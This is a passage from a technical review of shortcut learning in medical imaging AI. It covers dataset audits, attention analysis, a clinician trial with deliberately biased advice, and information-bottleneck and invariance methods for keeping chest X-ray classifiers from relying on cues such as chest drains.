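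Researchers randomly split 46,894 normal chest X-rays from one hospital into two halves, altered the contrast of one half, and trained networks to tell the halves apart. None of the patients had a recorded disease, so the networks could learn only the difference in contrast. The researchers trained a second set in the same way for sharpness. They call these networks "shortcut detectives".

Each detective had to pass two tests. The first used COVID-19 X-rays from Henry Ford Health, which had collected its positive and negative images in the same hospitals over the same months. A detective that responded to the disease would have separated the positive images from the negative ones, but the AUROCs were between 47% and 56%. In the second test, the researchers altered the contrast or sharpness of only the positive or only the negative images, and the detectives separated the two sets perfectly.

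Zhang and colleagues then applied the detectives to four other COVID-19 collections. In COVIDx, a public collection compiled by computer scientists, the sharpness and contrast detectives separated positive from negative images with AUROCs of 84% and 81%. In three collections curated by medical professionals, their AUROCs were between 45% and 56%. A COVID-19 classifier trained on COVIDx scored 100% on held-out COVIDx images but only 57% to 61% on the other three collections. A classifier trained on the Henry Ford images scored 78% on its own held-out images and 75% to 79% on the same three collections.

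The comparison between the two classifiers is strong evidence that COVIDx contained shortcuts. It is weaker evidence that contrast and sharpness caused the failure, because COVIDx could have contained other shortcuts and the researchers did not equalise contrast and sharpness and retrain the classifier. A detective finds only the property it was trained to detect, so a dataset that passes may still contain other shortcuts. One of the three collections that passed came from the Valencia region, where DeGrave and colleagues suspected that differences between hospitals had helped their networks.

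*A Bio-Inspired Framework for Reducing Appearance Bias Dominance and Framing Sensitivity* (Batchuluun, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses similar alterations during training. The method blurs the lungs to weaken texture, shuffles them in 16 tiles to disrupt shape, and halves their brightness. It penalises a network if one of these changes affects its output much more than the others. One network's score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, rose from 0.899 to 0.931. However, the training and test images came from the same pool of sources, so this gain doesn't show that the network had stopped using shortcuts. It is also unclear why a network should depend equally on texture, shape and brightness, since the main sign of a pneumothorax, for example, is a line.

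### Attention to printed text

In *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026) looked for the parts of a vision transformer that respond to text printed on an X-ray. This type of network cuts an image into small squares, 196 in this case, and combines information from them over several layers. Each layer contains units called attention heads. A head assigns each square a weight that determines how much the square contributes to the head's output.

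On the first X-ray the researchers examined, one of the network's 144 attention heads put 34.6% of its weight on a single square in the top left corner, where there was printed text. An even spread would have put 0.5% on each square. The head put more than twice as much weight on that corner as on the centre of the image in 62% of 200 COVID-19 X-rays and 79% of 200 images from the NIH archive. Two other vision transformers had heads that behaved similarly.

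Muhumuza and Kalenzi replaced the text with imitation tissue to check that the text was responsible. The head's weight on the lung area rose by an average of 52% in the images where it had favoured the corner, and hardly changed in the others. This is good evidence that the content of the corner controls where the head puts its weight.

The evidence that diagnoses depend on this head is much weaker. The network was trained on everyday photographs, not X-rays, so it could not have learned to associate printed text with a disease. The head may simply respond to strong local contrast. The researchers also disabled it in a network further trained to diagnose chest X-rays, which changed 4.9% of the diagnoses in images where the head favoured the corner and 5.2% in the rest. Disabling two more heads as well changed 9.8% and 11.7%. If the diagnoses had depended on these heads reading the text, more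 diagnoses should have changed in the first group.

Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that removing three heads is not enough because many other parts of the network also carry the information about the text. That is possible, but the result would have been the same if the network ignored the text when making a diagnosis. Erasing the text and counting how many diagnoses change would be a more direct test, but the researchers report only how the attention weights changed.

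### Auditing a dataset before training

G-AUDIT, a method from Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), examines the training data before anyone trains a diagnostic model. In *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025) start from the idea that a recorded attribute, such as the camera or the patient's age, can be a shortcut only if it helps predict the diagnosis (utility) and the network can recover it from the image (detectability).

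Utility is the mutual information between the attribute and the label, adjusted for the number of categories, so that a perfect match scores 1. Calculating it requires only the records, not the images. The drain in the earlier example, which matched the diagnosis in 75% of cases, would score about 0.19.

To measure detectability, the researchers train a fairly small network to predict the attribute from the image. They split the dataset into parts and get the predictions for each part from a network trained only on the others. Detectability is the mutual information between these predictions and the true values, on the same scale.

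When the disease causes what the image shows, an attribute such as the clinic can seem detectable even if it left no trace of its own in the image. For example, if one clinic supplies most of the melanomas, a network could guess the clinic by recognising melanoma. Drenkow and colleagues therefore train separate attribute predictors on the malignant and the benign images. They omit this step when the label is a judgement about the content of the image or text, because both the content and the attribute may then influence the label, and dividing the data by label could create a link between them.

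The final step is to rank the attributes. Drenkow and colleagues tested the method on a public collection of 25,331 photographs of skin lesions, labelled malignant or benign:

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Patient's age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Location on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
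| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

An image's year and dimensions probably indicate which camera or clinic it came from. The researchers had resized every image to the same dimensions before the audit, so the network must have recovered the original size from other traces. ICT&health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (2026) describes how a camera can become linked to cancer risk. Two clinics supplied skin photographs taken with different cameras, and one clinic mainly treated patients at high risk of cancer. One of the clinics also often placed a ruler beside the lesion.

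A yes-or-no mark with a utility of 0.052 would match the diagnosis in about 63% of images if the mark and the diagnosis were each evenly split. To estimate how much damage such a weak link could do, Drenkow and colleagues added an artificial mark to the images, trained diagnostic networks on them, and tested the networks on images in which the mark always pointed to the wrong diagnosis. When the mark was set to the utility they had measured for the real attributes, the AUROC fell by about 20 percentage points.

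Someone with medical knowledge has to review the ranking to decide which attributes are shortcuts, because some, such as age, can be legitimate risk factors. G-AUDIT also covers only recorded attributes. Drenkow and colleagues suggest that it would have found the chest drains in pneumothorax images automatically, but the NIH archive did not record drains.

### Planted and natural cues

When researchers plant a cue and the model's output changes, they know what caused the change, but it is harder to tell how strongly the model would respond to a cue that already occurs in hospital images. The artificial mark in the G-AUDIT test was always easy to detect, whereas a real chest drain can be faint or partly hidden. The mark was also misleading in every test image, whereas real drains are unlikely to appear only in patients without a pneumothorax. The fall of 20 points is therefore closer to an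 upper limit on the effect of a real cue than to a forecast of it.

Tests with a planted cue can also underestimate the problem, because a real drain often appears alongside other traces of intensive care, while a single mark added at random does not. Natural cues may also vary more. When Zhang and colleagues changed the contrast of whole groups of images by a fixed procedure, networks trained to tell the groups apart did so perfectly. The same kind of network scored 81% to 84% on COVIDx, where the differences arose naturally.

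Masking adds something artificial to a natural image, such as a black rectangle in place of the lungs. The masked image is then unlike anything the network was trained on, and training it on masked images first would make it a different network from the one a hospital would use.

### Clinicians who receive biased advice

A model that relies on a shortcut might do little harm if doctors noticed its mistakes. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether clinicians do notice, in a randomised experiment with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including their symptoms, laboratory results and chest X-rays. For each patient, they judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive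 pulmonary disease (COPD), a long-term narrowing of the airways, was a cause.

Participants judged the first two cases without a model's advice, and 73.0% of these judgements were correct. In the next six cases they also saw a model's estimates, which came from a standard model in three cases and a biased model in the other three. The trial registration, which Syfrah reproduces, lists three biases. One model always gave a high probability of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over, another always gave a high probability of heart failure to patients with a body mass index of at least 30, and the third always gave a high probability of COPD when the researchers had applied a certain filter to the X-ray. Each participant encountered only one of these biases, and the standard model provided the estimates for the other two diseases.

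Half the participants also received an explanation with any estimate above 50 out of 100, in the form of a saliency map laid over the X-ray as a heatmap. The table gives the change in accuracy from the first two cases, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Source of advice | Without heatmap | With heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 (+0.5 to +5.2) | +4.4 (+2.0 to +6.9) |
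| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The biased advice lowered clinicians' accuracy far more than the standard advice raised it. The Hospitalist reports that most of the loss came from lower specificity, so clinicians more often diagnosed a disease the patient did not have. This is consistent with the design, because all three biased models overestimated the probability of disease. A model that detects drains instead of the disease would make the opposite mistake in patients without a drain, giving the disease too low a probability. The experiment did not test whether such an underestimate would lead clinicians to overlook a disease.

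With the biased models, clinicians who saw heatmaps were 2.3 percentage points more accurate than those who did not, but the confidence interval ran from −2.7 to 7.2. The heatmaps may have helped a little or not at all. Even a 7.2-point gain would not have made up for the 11.3-point loss.

The heatmaps showed the shortcuts plainly. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reproduces one from a network that researchers trained to predict age but presented to participants as a pneumonia detector. It highlights the bones instead of the lungs. The patient did not have pneumonia, but some clinicians diagnosed it anyway. A real model that used both the lungs and a shortcut would probably produce a more plausible heatmap, so the error would be harder to notice. Such a model would also be right more often than one that gives every patient over 80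 a high probability of pneumonia.

The participants were younger than average and answered an online survey, so they may have been less careful than they would be with their own patients. They were not radiologists, who might have been quicker to question a pneumonia heatmap that highlighted the collarbones. Every participant saw the cases without advice first, so practice or fatigue could have affected comparisons with their starting accuracy. The comparison between clinicians with and without heatmaps does not have this weakness, because the researchers assigned the clinicians to these groups at random.

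## The argument that compression discards shortcuts

Recording whether a patient has a pneumothorax takes at most one bit of information, and a chest X-ray contains far more. A compressed representation has to leave out most of the information in the X-ray, and the training objective determines whether that includes the shortcuts.

### The information bottleneck

*The information bottleneck method* (Tishby, Pereira and Bialek, 1999) starts with the problem of compressing signals such as speech. A transcript takes far fewer bits than a recording and still preserves every word, so most of the recording must be irrelevant to the words. But listing in advance which details of the sound matter is practically impossible. Tishby and colleagues proposed choosing a second variable, such as the transcript, and keeping the information in the signal that helps to predict it.

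In diagnosis, the signal is the image *X*, the second variable is the label *Y*, and the compressed signal is the representation *Z*. The information bottleneck chooses the encoder that minimises

I(*X*;*Z*) − β I(*Z*;*Y*).

The first term is the mutual information between the image and the representation, which is roughly how many bits about each image the encoder keeps. One bit is enough to sort the images into two equally common groups, and two bits are enough for four. The second term is the information that the representation carries about the label. It cannot exceed I(*X*;*Y*), the information that the image carries about the label, because the image is the encoder's only input.

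The number β is the largest number of bits about the image that are worth keeping to gain one bit about the label. When β is 0, the best encoder gives every image the same representation. As β grows, the best encoder keeps more detail.

In the earlier example from Kina and Petersen, where the drain matched the diagnosis in 75% of cases, recording the drain takes 1 bit and provides 0.19 bits of information about the diagnosis, so it is worth keeping only if β is above 5.3. A sign that fully determined the diagnosis would also take 1 bit but would provide a full bit of information, so it would be worth keeping as soon as β exceeded 1. Once the representation included that sign, adding the drain would use more bits without providing any more information about the diagnosis, so it would not be worth keeping at any β.

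However, the objective does not refer to causes, so some later methods add causal knowledge from outside. In a simulation in *Causally-Aware Information Bottleneck for Domain Adaptation* (Javidian, 2026), a bottleneck given only the target's known causes explained 82% of the target's variation in new data, while one given every variable did far worse than always guessing the average.

### A version that networks can use

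Calculating I(*X*;*Z*) requires knowing how the representation is distributed over all possible images. This is feasible for small discrete datasets and for bell-shaped (Gaussian) data, but not for X-rays. Ordinary networks also output continuous numbers, which can hold unlimited information. Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018) note in *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios* that the encoder therefore has to add noise or round its output to keep the mutual information finite.

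Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*, introduced a version that solves both problems. For each number in the representation, the encoder produces a mean and a spread instead of a fixed value. The computer then draws the number at random from the bell curve with that mean and spread, and the classification head makes its prediction from the numbers drawn. Training minimises the average over all images of

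−log *q*(*y*|*z*) + λ KL[*p*(*z*|*x*) ‖ *r*(*z*)].

The first term is the usual prediction error, where *q*(*y*|*z*) is the probability that the head gives to the correct label. Reducing this error raises the minimum amount of information that *Z* must carry about the label, because I(*Z*;*Y*) is at least the entropy of the label minus the average error.

The second term is a penalty. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero only if they are the same. Here it compares the encoder's bell curve for one image, *p*(*z*|*x*), with a fixed reference curve, *r*(*z*), that has a mean of 0 and a spread of 1. An encoder that used the reference curve for every image would have a penalty of zero, but its output would be noise. To pass on any information about the image, it has to change the mean or the spread, and either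 change makes the penalty greater than zero.

Suppose the representation is a single number, and the encoder gives it a mean of +1 for sick patients and −1 for healthy ones, with a spread of 0.5 for both. The two curves barely overlap, so the head can nearly always tell the groups apart. The penalty is 1.18 bits per image, but the number can carry at most 1 bit about which group the patient belongs to. The average penalty is never smaller than the true information, because it equals I(*X*;*Z*) plus the mismatch between the reference curve and the overall distribution of the representations (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Rethinking the Information Bottleneck*). Training therefore lowers an upper limit on the information rather than the information itself.

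The weight λ corresponds to 1/β in the original objective, so a larger λ means more compression. Alemi and colleagues also call this weight β, as do many later papers, so a "large β" can mean either strong or weak compression.

### Changing the strength of compression

Alemi and colleagues tested different weights on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. An ordinary network misread 1.38% of the test digits, and their best network, with a weight of 0.001, misread 1.13%. With much smaller weights, the encoder reduced its noise almost to zero and the network fitted the training digits better than the test digits. With weights above about 0.01, the error rose steeply, and the representation held less than the 3.3 bits about the image needed to distinguish ten digits.

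The exact objective would behave differently. Kolchinsky and colleagues examined the case in which the image completely determines the label, as it does in any archive where each image appears once with one label. If β is below 1 in the original objective, the best representation is empty. If β is above 1, a bare copy of the label is optimal, however large β is. Changing β therefore switches between these two representations instead of producing a series of increasingly detailed ones. They proved that nearly the same happens when the image almost determines the label.

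According to this analysis, the networks trained on digits should have kept the label until the weight reached 1, but they lost it at about 0.01. The cause must have been either the approximations in the trainable version or the training itself. The theory therefore gives developers little help in choosing a suitable weight, and they have to find one by trial.

*Refining the Information Bottleneck via Adversarial Information Separation* (2026) describes how a tight bottleneck keeps the dominant features and discards subtle ones, while a loose one lets through a good deal of noise. This is worrying for pneumothorax, because a tight bottleneck might keep the chest drain and discard the faint edge of the lung.

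### A limit on irrelevant information

Achille and Soatto (2017), in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, proved that compression limits how much a representation can contain about a nuisance. They define a nuisance *N* as anything that affects the image but is independent of the label, so that I(*N*;*Y*) = 0. They also require that the representation keep all the information about the label that the image contains, so that I(*Z*;*Y*) = I(*X*;*Y*). Then

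I(*Z*;*N*) ≤ I(*Z*;*X*) − I(*X*;*Y*).

The proof takes four steps:

1. The encoder receives only the image, so the representation cannot contain more information about the label and the nuisance together than about the image: I(*Z*;*Y*,*N*) ≤ I(*Z*;*X*).
2. The information about both is the information about the nuisance plus the information about the label once the nuisance is known: I(*Z*;*Y*,*N*) = I(*Z*;*N*) + I(*Z*;*Y*|*N*).
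3. The nuisance is independent of the label, so knowing it cannot reduce what the representation adds about the label: I(*Z*;*Y*|*N*) ≥ I(*Z*;*Y*).
4. The representation keeps everything about the label, so I(*Z*;*Y*) = I(*X*;*Y*). Putting the steps together gives the bound.

If the label requires 1 bit and the representation holds 5, at most 4 bits can concern a nuisance, and if the representation holds exactly 1 bit, none can. Achille and Soatto also proved that when the image determines the label, there is always some nuisance about which the representation contains exactly the surplus information, meaning the amount beyond what the label requires.

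They illustrated this with photographs of faces. After training networks to recognise 40 attributes, they used a second network to redraw each face from its representation. As they strengthened the penalty, the backgrounds and hairstyles in the redrawn pictures became more random, while the facial features remained. However, the penalty applied to the information stored in the network's weights, so it limited the information in the representation only indirectly.

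The third step of the proof assumes that the nuisance is independent of the label, but a shortcut is by definition not independent of the label in the training data. Zech and colleagues built five training sets, and the bound would cover information about the hospital only in the one where the hospitals had equal pneumonia rates. In that set, recognising the hospital would not have helped the network predict pneumonia.

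Achille and Soatto considered and rejected a weaker condition that might extend the bound to shortcuts by requiring only that *N* add nothing about the label once the image is known. If the image determines the label, nothing can add to it, so everything would count as a nuisance, including the edge of the collapsed lung.

Even for true nuisances, the bound can be too loose to be useful. In the best digit networks, the penalty was between 10 and 100 bits, whereas naming the digit takes 3.3 bits. If the penalty accurately measured the information kept, the bound would allow about 7 to 97 bits about nuisances, and recording whether an image contains a drain takes only 1 bit. Zhang and colleagues, who discuss the bound in connection with medical images, add that a single penalty on the total information kept does not control how an encoder divides it between information related to the label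 and other information. They constructed pairs of encoders that keep the same total but different amounts of information unrelated to the label.

### The lung edge and the drain

The argument that compression discards shortcuts themselves needs a different starting point. *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two yes-or-no features that translates easily to chest X-rays. Suppose that the edge of a collapsed lung is visible in half the images and determines the label, and that the presence of a chest drain matches the label in 90% of images, a stronger link than in the earlier example.

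The four combinations of edge and drain then have probabilities of 45%, 5%, 5% and 45%, so a representation that records both features holds 1.47 bits. A representation that records only one of them holds 1 bit. The last column of the table gives the value of the original objective when β is 2; lower is better.

| Features kept | Information about the image | Information about the label | Diagnostic error | Objective |
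|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 bits | 0 bits | 50% | 0 |
| Drain only | 1 bit | 0.53 bits | 10% | −0.06 |
| Edge and drain | 1.47 bits | 1 bit | 0% | −0.53 |
| Edge only | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0% | −1 |

Recording only the edge gives the lowest value for any β above 1. Recording the drain as well would add 0.47 bits and prevent no errors. Recording only the drain would take as many bits as recording only the edge and leave 10% of the diagnoses wrong.

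The example also shows that the nuisance bound does not extend to shortcuts. A representation that records only the edge holds 1 bit about the image, and the label requires 1 bit, so if the bound applied, the representation would contain no information about the drain. But the edge predicts the drain correctly in 90% of cases, so the representation contains 0.53 bits about the drain even though the encoder did not use it. Compression can stop a network from using the drain, but any representation that predicts the disease well in this archive will also predict the drain.

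### Why low error is not enough

Ordinary training could also find the edge, since a network that uses it makes no mistakes, but many other rules make no mistakes either. Suppose a simple classifier gives 1 point for a visible edge and 0.9 points for a drain, and calls a patient sick if the total exceeds 0.95. A sick patient without a drain scores 1 and a healthy patient with a drain scores 0.9, so the classifier classifies every patient in the archive correctly.

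The classifier is also right at a new hospital that differs only in how common drains are, because the same four combinations occur there. But if some healthy patients there have two drains and each drain adds points, they score 1.8 and the classifier classifies them as sick. A classifier that gave no points for drains would not make this mistake, but it would not have a lower training error.

Another approach is to train on data from several environments, such as hospitals, and require invariance, meaning that the same prediction rule must be optimal in all of them. Invariant risk minimisation is a training method based on this requirement, but it does not solve the problem here. If the drain matches the label in 90% of images at one hospital and 80% at another, the classifier that gives the drain 0.9 points still makes no errors at either, so it is optimal at both and meets the requirement.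 Ahuja and colleagues observe that even an unlimited number of hospitals would not rule out this classifier.

Compression does distinguish between these classifiers. The score of a classifier that uses only the edge has two possible values and an entropy of 1 bit. If the classifier also counts the drain, its score has four possible values (0, 0.9, 1 and 1.9) and an entropy of 1.47 bits.

In this very simple example, ordinary step-by-step training would eventually reduce the drain's influence to nothing, but very slowly. Ahuja and colleagues calculated how much a penalty on the spread of the scores would speed this up. By the time training with the penalty had reduced the drain's weight to at most 0.1% of the edge's weight, the drain's weight under ordinary training would still be at least 9% of the edge's.

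*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) explains part of the slowness. A network can use a shortcut to classify most examples correctly and confidently. The error on those examples is then close to zero, so they hardly push the network towards better features, and it may simply memorise the few examples that the shortcut gets wrong.

An experiment in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) supports the view that frequency alone can have this effect. The researchers made two copies of a set of pictures with no shortcut, then added a feature that agreed with the label in one copy and disagreed with it in the other. Networks relied more on this feature when the agreeing pictures outnumbered the disagreeing ones, even though the task was easy to learn without it.

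### What Ahuja and colleagues proved

Ahuja and colleagues extended the idea from two yes-or-no features to any number of numerical ones. Their method finds the classifiers with the lowest possible average training error and chooses the one whose output has the least entropy. It therefore never gives up training accuracy for more compression, as the original objective can.

Their Theorem 4 concerns the case in which the disease features contain everything the image can reveal about the label. This is the same condition that Jones and colleagues use to define an unbiased dataset. A fixed proportion of the labels may still be wrong at random. The theorem also requires the following:

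- The image is a reversible linear mixture of disease features and shortcuts, and a linear rule on the disease features gives the correct label, apart from the random errors.
- The disease features have a limited range in the training data, with a gap between the sick and the healthy.
- Every value that the disease features take at a new hospital also occurred at one of the training hospitals.
- In the training data, each shortcut is a linear function of the disease features plus independent noise with an average of zero and a limited range.

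Under these conditions, every classifier that the bottleneck method can return works as well at a new hospital as the best possible classifier, however the shortcuts change. This is true with or without the invariance requirement. Ordinary training and invariance alone don't guarantee this, because they can return classifiers that use the shortcuts.

The proof is by contradiction, starting from the assumption that the best classifier uses a shortcut. The shortcut is a function of the disease features plus noise, so the classifier's score is also a function of those features plus some noise. The classifier labels the training patients correctly whatever the noise is, even when it pushes the score the wrong way, so removing the noise cannot move any of them to the wrong side of the boundary. Removing it also lowers the entropy of the score, because the sum of two independent varying quantities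 has more entropy than either alone. The new classifier makes no more errors and has a more compressed output, so the original cannot have been the best.

The condition on the range of the disease features is needed because Ahuja and colleagues proved earlier in the paper that no fixed procedure can guarantee success if the new hospital may have patients who fall in a gap between the healthy and sick patients in the training data. Suppose every healthy patient in the training data has no air around the lung and every sick patient has a pocket at least 2 centimetres wide. A boundary at 0.5 centimetres fits these data as well as one at 1.5, and the data don't determine which is right. But the two boundaries give different diagnoses for a patient at the new hospital with a pocket of 1 centimetre.

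Deng and Jia (2022) showed in *Counterfactual Supervision-based Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* that this condition is stricter than necessary, at least for their own modified method. New values of the disease features do no harm if every rule based on those features that was best in training is still best at the new hospital.

The last condition fits the chest drain fairly well, since the decision to insert one depends partly on the size of the air pocket and partly on factors such as local equipment. The first condition is much less realistic, because an X-ray is not a linear mixture of a lung edge and a drain. Ahuja and colleagues acknowledge that for non-linear mixtures one would first have to recover the separate features. Existing methods for this need strong assumptions of their own.

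### Tests on simulated data, digits and photographs

Entropy is hard to minimise directly, so in their experiments Ahuja and colleagues penalised the variance of the network's output or of its representation. Of all distributions with a given variance, a bell curve has the most entropy, so reducing the variance lowers the maximum possible entropy.

The closest test of the theory was a simulation called "Example 2". The task was to tell cows from camels using one set of numbers for the animal and another for the background, which was grass or sand. Only the animal determined the label, but its numbers were a hundred times smaller than those for the background. In the three training environments, the background matched the animal in 95%, 97% and 99% of cases.

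With three training environments, ordinary training had a test error of 0.42, not much better than guessing, and invariance alone had an error of 0.45. The bottleneck alone reduced the error to 0.00, as did combining it with invariance. With six environments, the error was 0.37 for ordinary training and 0.02 for the bottleneck alone, but 0.43 for the combination. The theorem also covers the combination, so this failure probably came from the approximate penalties or the weights the researchers gave them.

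The other tests used images. In the first, each handwritten digit had its own colour in either 90% or all of the training pictures, depending on the environment, and a random colour in the test pictures. The second used Terra Incognita, a collection of wildlife photographs from fixed cameras, and tested the networks on a location not used in training. In the third, based on the COCO photograph collection, each of ten kinds of object had its own background colour in 80% of the training pictures, and the test pictures had new background colours. The table shows the percentage of test images that the networks classified correctly.

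| Test | Ordinary training | Bottleneck | Invariance | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 60.3% | 71.8% | 61.5% | 71.8% |
| Wildlife photographs | 49.8% | 56.4% | 54.6% | 54.1% |
| Objects on coloured backgrounds | 22.7% | 31.7% | 18.5% | 25.1% |

The bottleneck improved on ordinary training every time, but by much less than in the simulation. For the coloured digits, Ahuja and colleagues also trained a network on pictures whose colour was unrelated to the digit, and it classified 99.0% correctly. The bottleneck therefore recovered only about 30% of the accuracy lost to the shortcut. In their summary, they describe its results on tests of this kind as close to those of a network trained without the shortcut, which is true of the simulation but not of the digits.

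The digit result is more convincing because the researchers chose the strength of the penalty without needing to see the test conditions. They used pictures with the same link between digit and colour as the training data. Developers who sell a model to a hospital are in a similar position, because they cannot tune it on data they do not have.

The wildlife result is less certain. It comes from three training runs and one test location. The gain was 6.6 percentage points, but the accuracy of ordinary training varied between runs with a standard deviation of 4.4 points. The gain on coloured backgrounds is clearer, but the network still misclassified more than two-thirds of the pictures.

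Ahuja and colleagues assumed that the people who labelled the two photograph collections did not need to look at the background, so they counted both collections as cases in which the true features determine the label. Someone who labels a photograph of a camel can usually ignore the sand. But if a drain influenced a radiologist's label, the lung edge does not fully determine that label.

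## When compression keeps the shortcut

The guarantees for compression depend on conditions that medical datasets can easily violate. Achille and Soatto's bound applies only to variables that are independent of the label, so it does not cover shortcuts. The theorem of Ahuja and colleagues covers shortcuts, but only if the disease features contain all the information in the image about the label.

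But visible signs often leave a diagnosis uncertain. Suppose a patient lies flat and the X-ray shows no lung edge, but a CT scan reveals a pneumothorax. The doctors insert a drain because of the CT scan, which also determines the label in the archive. The drain then provides information about the label that the visible edge does not. Ahuja and colleagues call the disease features "partially informative" in such cases. They consider these cases rare in collections labelled by people, since they arise when an object is too blurred to recognise and the labeller has to rely on the background. In X-rays, however, faint and hidden signs are common.

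### A drain that predicts the label better than the lung edge

Ahuja and colleagues give a counterexample to their own method for this situation. Using the error rates from one of their experiments, suppose that half the patients are sick, that the visible edge agrees with the label in 75% of images and the drain in 90%, and that their errors are independent.

Recording either feature takes 1 bit. Seeing the edge leaves 0.81 bits of uncertainty about the label, so the edge provides 0.19 bits of information. Seeing the drain leaves only 0.47 bits, so the drain provides 0.53. The table gives the information bottleneck objective when β is 4 (lower is better). The last column is for a new hospital where the drain agrees with the label in only 10% of cases.

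| Features kept | Information about the image | Information about the label | Objective | Errors in the archive | Errors at the new hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| Edge only | 1 bit | 0.19 bits | 0.25 | 25% | 25% |
| Drain only | 1 bit | 0.53 bits | −1.12 | 10% | 90% |
| Edge and drain | 1.88 bits | 0.60 bits | −0.52 | 10% | 90% |

The best choice is to record only the drain. Recording only the edge is worse than recording nothing.

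No other value of β would make the model diagnose from the edge instead of the drain. Among these four representations, the empty one is best until β reaches 1.9, the drain alone is best from 1.9 to 12.6, and both features together are best above 12.6. Even with both features, the edge only changes how confident the model is. The more likely diagnosis always follows the drain, because the drain is right in three out of four cases where the two disagree.

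A complete reversal at the new hospital is an extreme assumption. If the hospital took its X-rays before anyone inserted a drain, a model that relied on drains would classify every patient as healthy and be wrong about half of them. A model that relied on the edge would still be right in 75% of cases.

In the original counterexample, apart from random errors, a patient is labeled sick if exactly one of two disease features is present. Recording both features takes 2 bits, while recording the shortcut takes 1, which further favors the shortcut.

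### Adding invariance across hospitals

Data from several hospitals can help if the drain is more reliable at some than at others. Suppose the drain agrees with the label in 90% of images at one hospital and 80% at another, while the edge agrees in 75% at both. A model that uses only the drain should give a patient with a drain a 90% probability of disease at the first hospital and 80% at the second. No single rule is optimal at both, so the drain fails the invariance requirement. The edge meets the requirement because a model that uses only the edge should predict 75% at both hospitals.

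The requirement has to apply to probabilities, because the rule "a drain means disease" makes the fewest errors at both hospitals even though its reliability differs between them. The training error also needs a limit, because an empty representation meets the requirement too: a model with no information about the patient should predict a 50% probability of disease at every hospital. In this example the limit has to allow an error rate of 25%, although a model that used the drain would average only 15% over the two hospitals. Developers rarely know in advance how much accuracy they should give up.

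Ahuja and colleagues therefore combine the two ideas. Their method chooses the model whose output has the least entropy among those that meet the invariance requirement and stay within the error limit. Some datasets need both invariance and compression. For example, doctors might insert drains after seeing the lung edge on the X-ray and give oxygen masks after seeing a CT scan, with both habits varying between hospitals. Once the edge is known, the drain adds no information about the label at any hospital, so compression excludes it but invariance does not. The mask does add information, so compression might keep it, but invariance excludes it because the mask's reliability varies between hospitals.

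There is a guarantee for partially informative features when the model predicts a number, such as the width of an air pocket, from a linear mixture of features. It requires more than twice as many environments as the input has dimensions. An X-ray of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 dimensions, so a linear model working directly on the pixels would need data from more than 100,000 hospitals to meet this condition. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so fewer hospitals might be enough. A representation of ten numbers would need only 21, but someone would first have to compress the X-ray to those ten numbers without losing the signs of disease.

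The error rates in the table above come from a test with coloured digits. The task was to say whether a handwritten digit was below 5, and the researchers deliberately reversed 25% of the labels. The colour, red or green, agreed with the final label in 80% of pictures in one training environment and 90% in the other, but only 10% in the test pictures. A network trained on pictures with uninformative colours scored 70.4%. The other scores depended heavily on how the researchers chose the strength of the penalties:

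| Method | Strength chosen on pictures like the test pictures | Strength chosen on pictures like the training pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 16.8% | 17.2% |
| Bottleneck | 50.2% | 17.7% |
| Invariance | 67.0% | 16.5% |
| Both | 67.7% | 18.4% |

In the first column, the bottleneck alone did no better than chance. This fits the calculation above, where any penalty strong enough to remove the drain also removes the edge. Invariance recovered almost all the lost accuracy, and adding the bottleneck to it made no clear difference.

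Every method failed in the second column, which is closer to what a developer would face. In the held-out training pictures, colour predicts the label correctly 85% of the time and the digit only 75%, so a network scores higher by using colour. Anyone who sets the penalty's strength by accuracy on such pictures will therefore make it too weak to work. To get the results in the first column, the researchers used 2,500 labelled pictures from the test conditions. A developer with that many labelled X-rays from the new hospital could have found the shortcut with an ordinary external test.

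A simulation called "Example 3" was harder still. Each case had disease features, numbers centred on +0.1 for one label and −0.1 for the other. It also had shortcuts, whose centres were typically about ten times as far from zero. Ahuja and colleagues drew the shortcuts' centres afresh for each environment, so a number that indicated disease in one could indicate health in the next. With three training environments, all four methods had errors of 48% or 49%, while a model trained without the shortcuts had an error of 1%. With six environments, the error was 33% for ordinary training, 26% for the bottleneck, 14% for invariance and 19% for the combination. The results varied so much between the 50 simulated datasets that the difference between invariance and the combination may be due to chance.

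The failure with three environments probably occurred because there were at least as many shortcuts as environments. In that case, some weighted sum of the shortcuts will generally have the same relationship to the label in all the training environments. That sum meets the invariance requirement but stops working in a new environment. X-rays contain many cues to the ward, the machine and the patient's treatment, but few research groups have images from more than a handful of hospitals.

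Ahuja and colleagues recommend combining invariance with the bottleneck when developers do not know whether the disease features are fully informative. Their theory supports this better than the experiments do. In a simulation with a numerical target, invariance alone closed about 75% of the gap between ordinary training and training without shortcuts, while the combination closed 57%. When the disease features determined the label, the combination failed with six environments, although the bottleneck alone succeeded.

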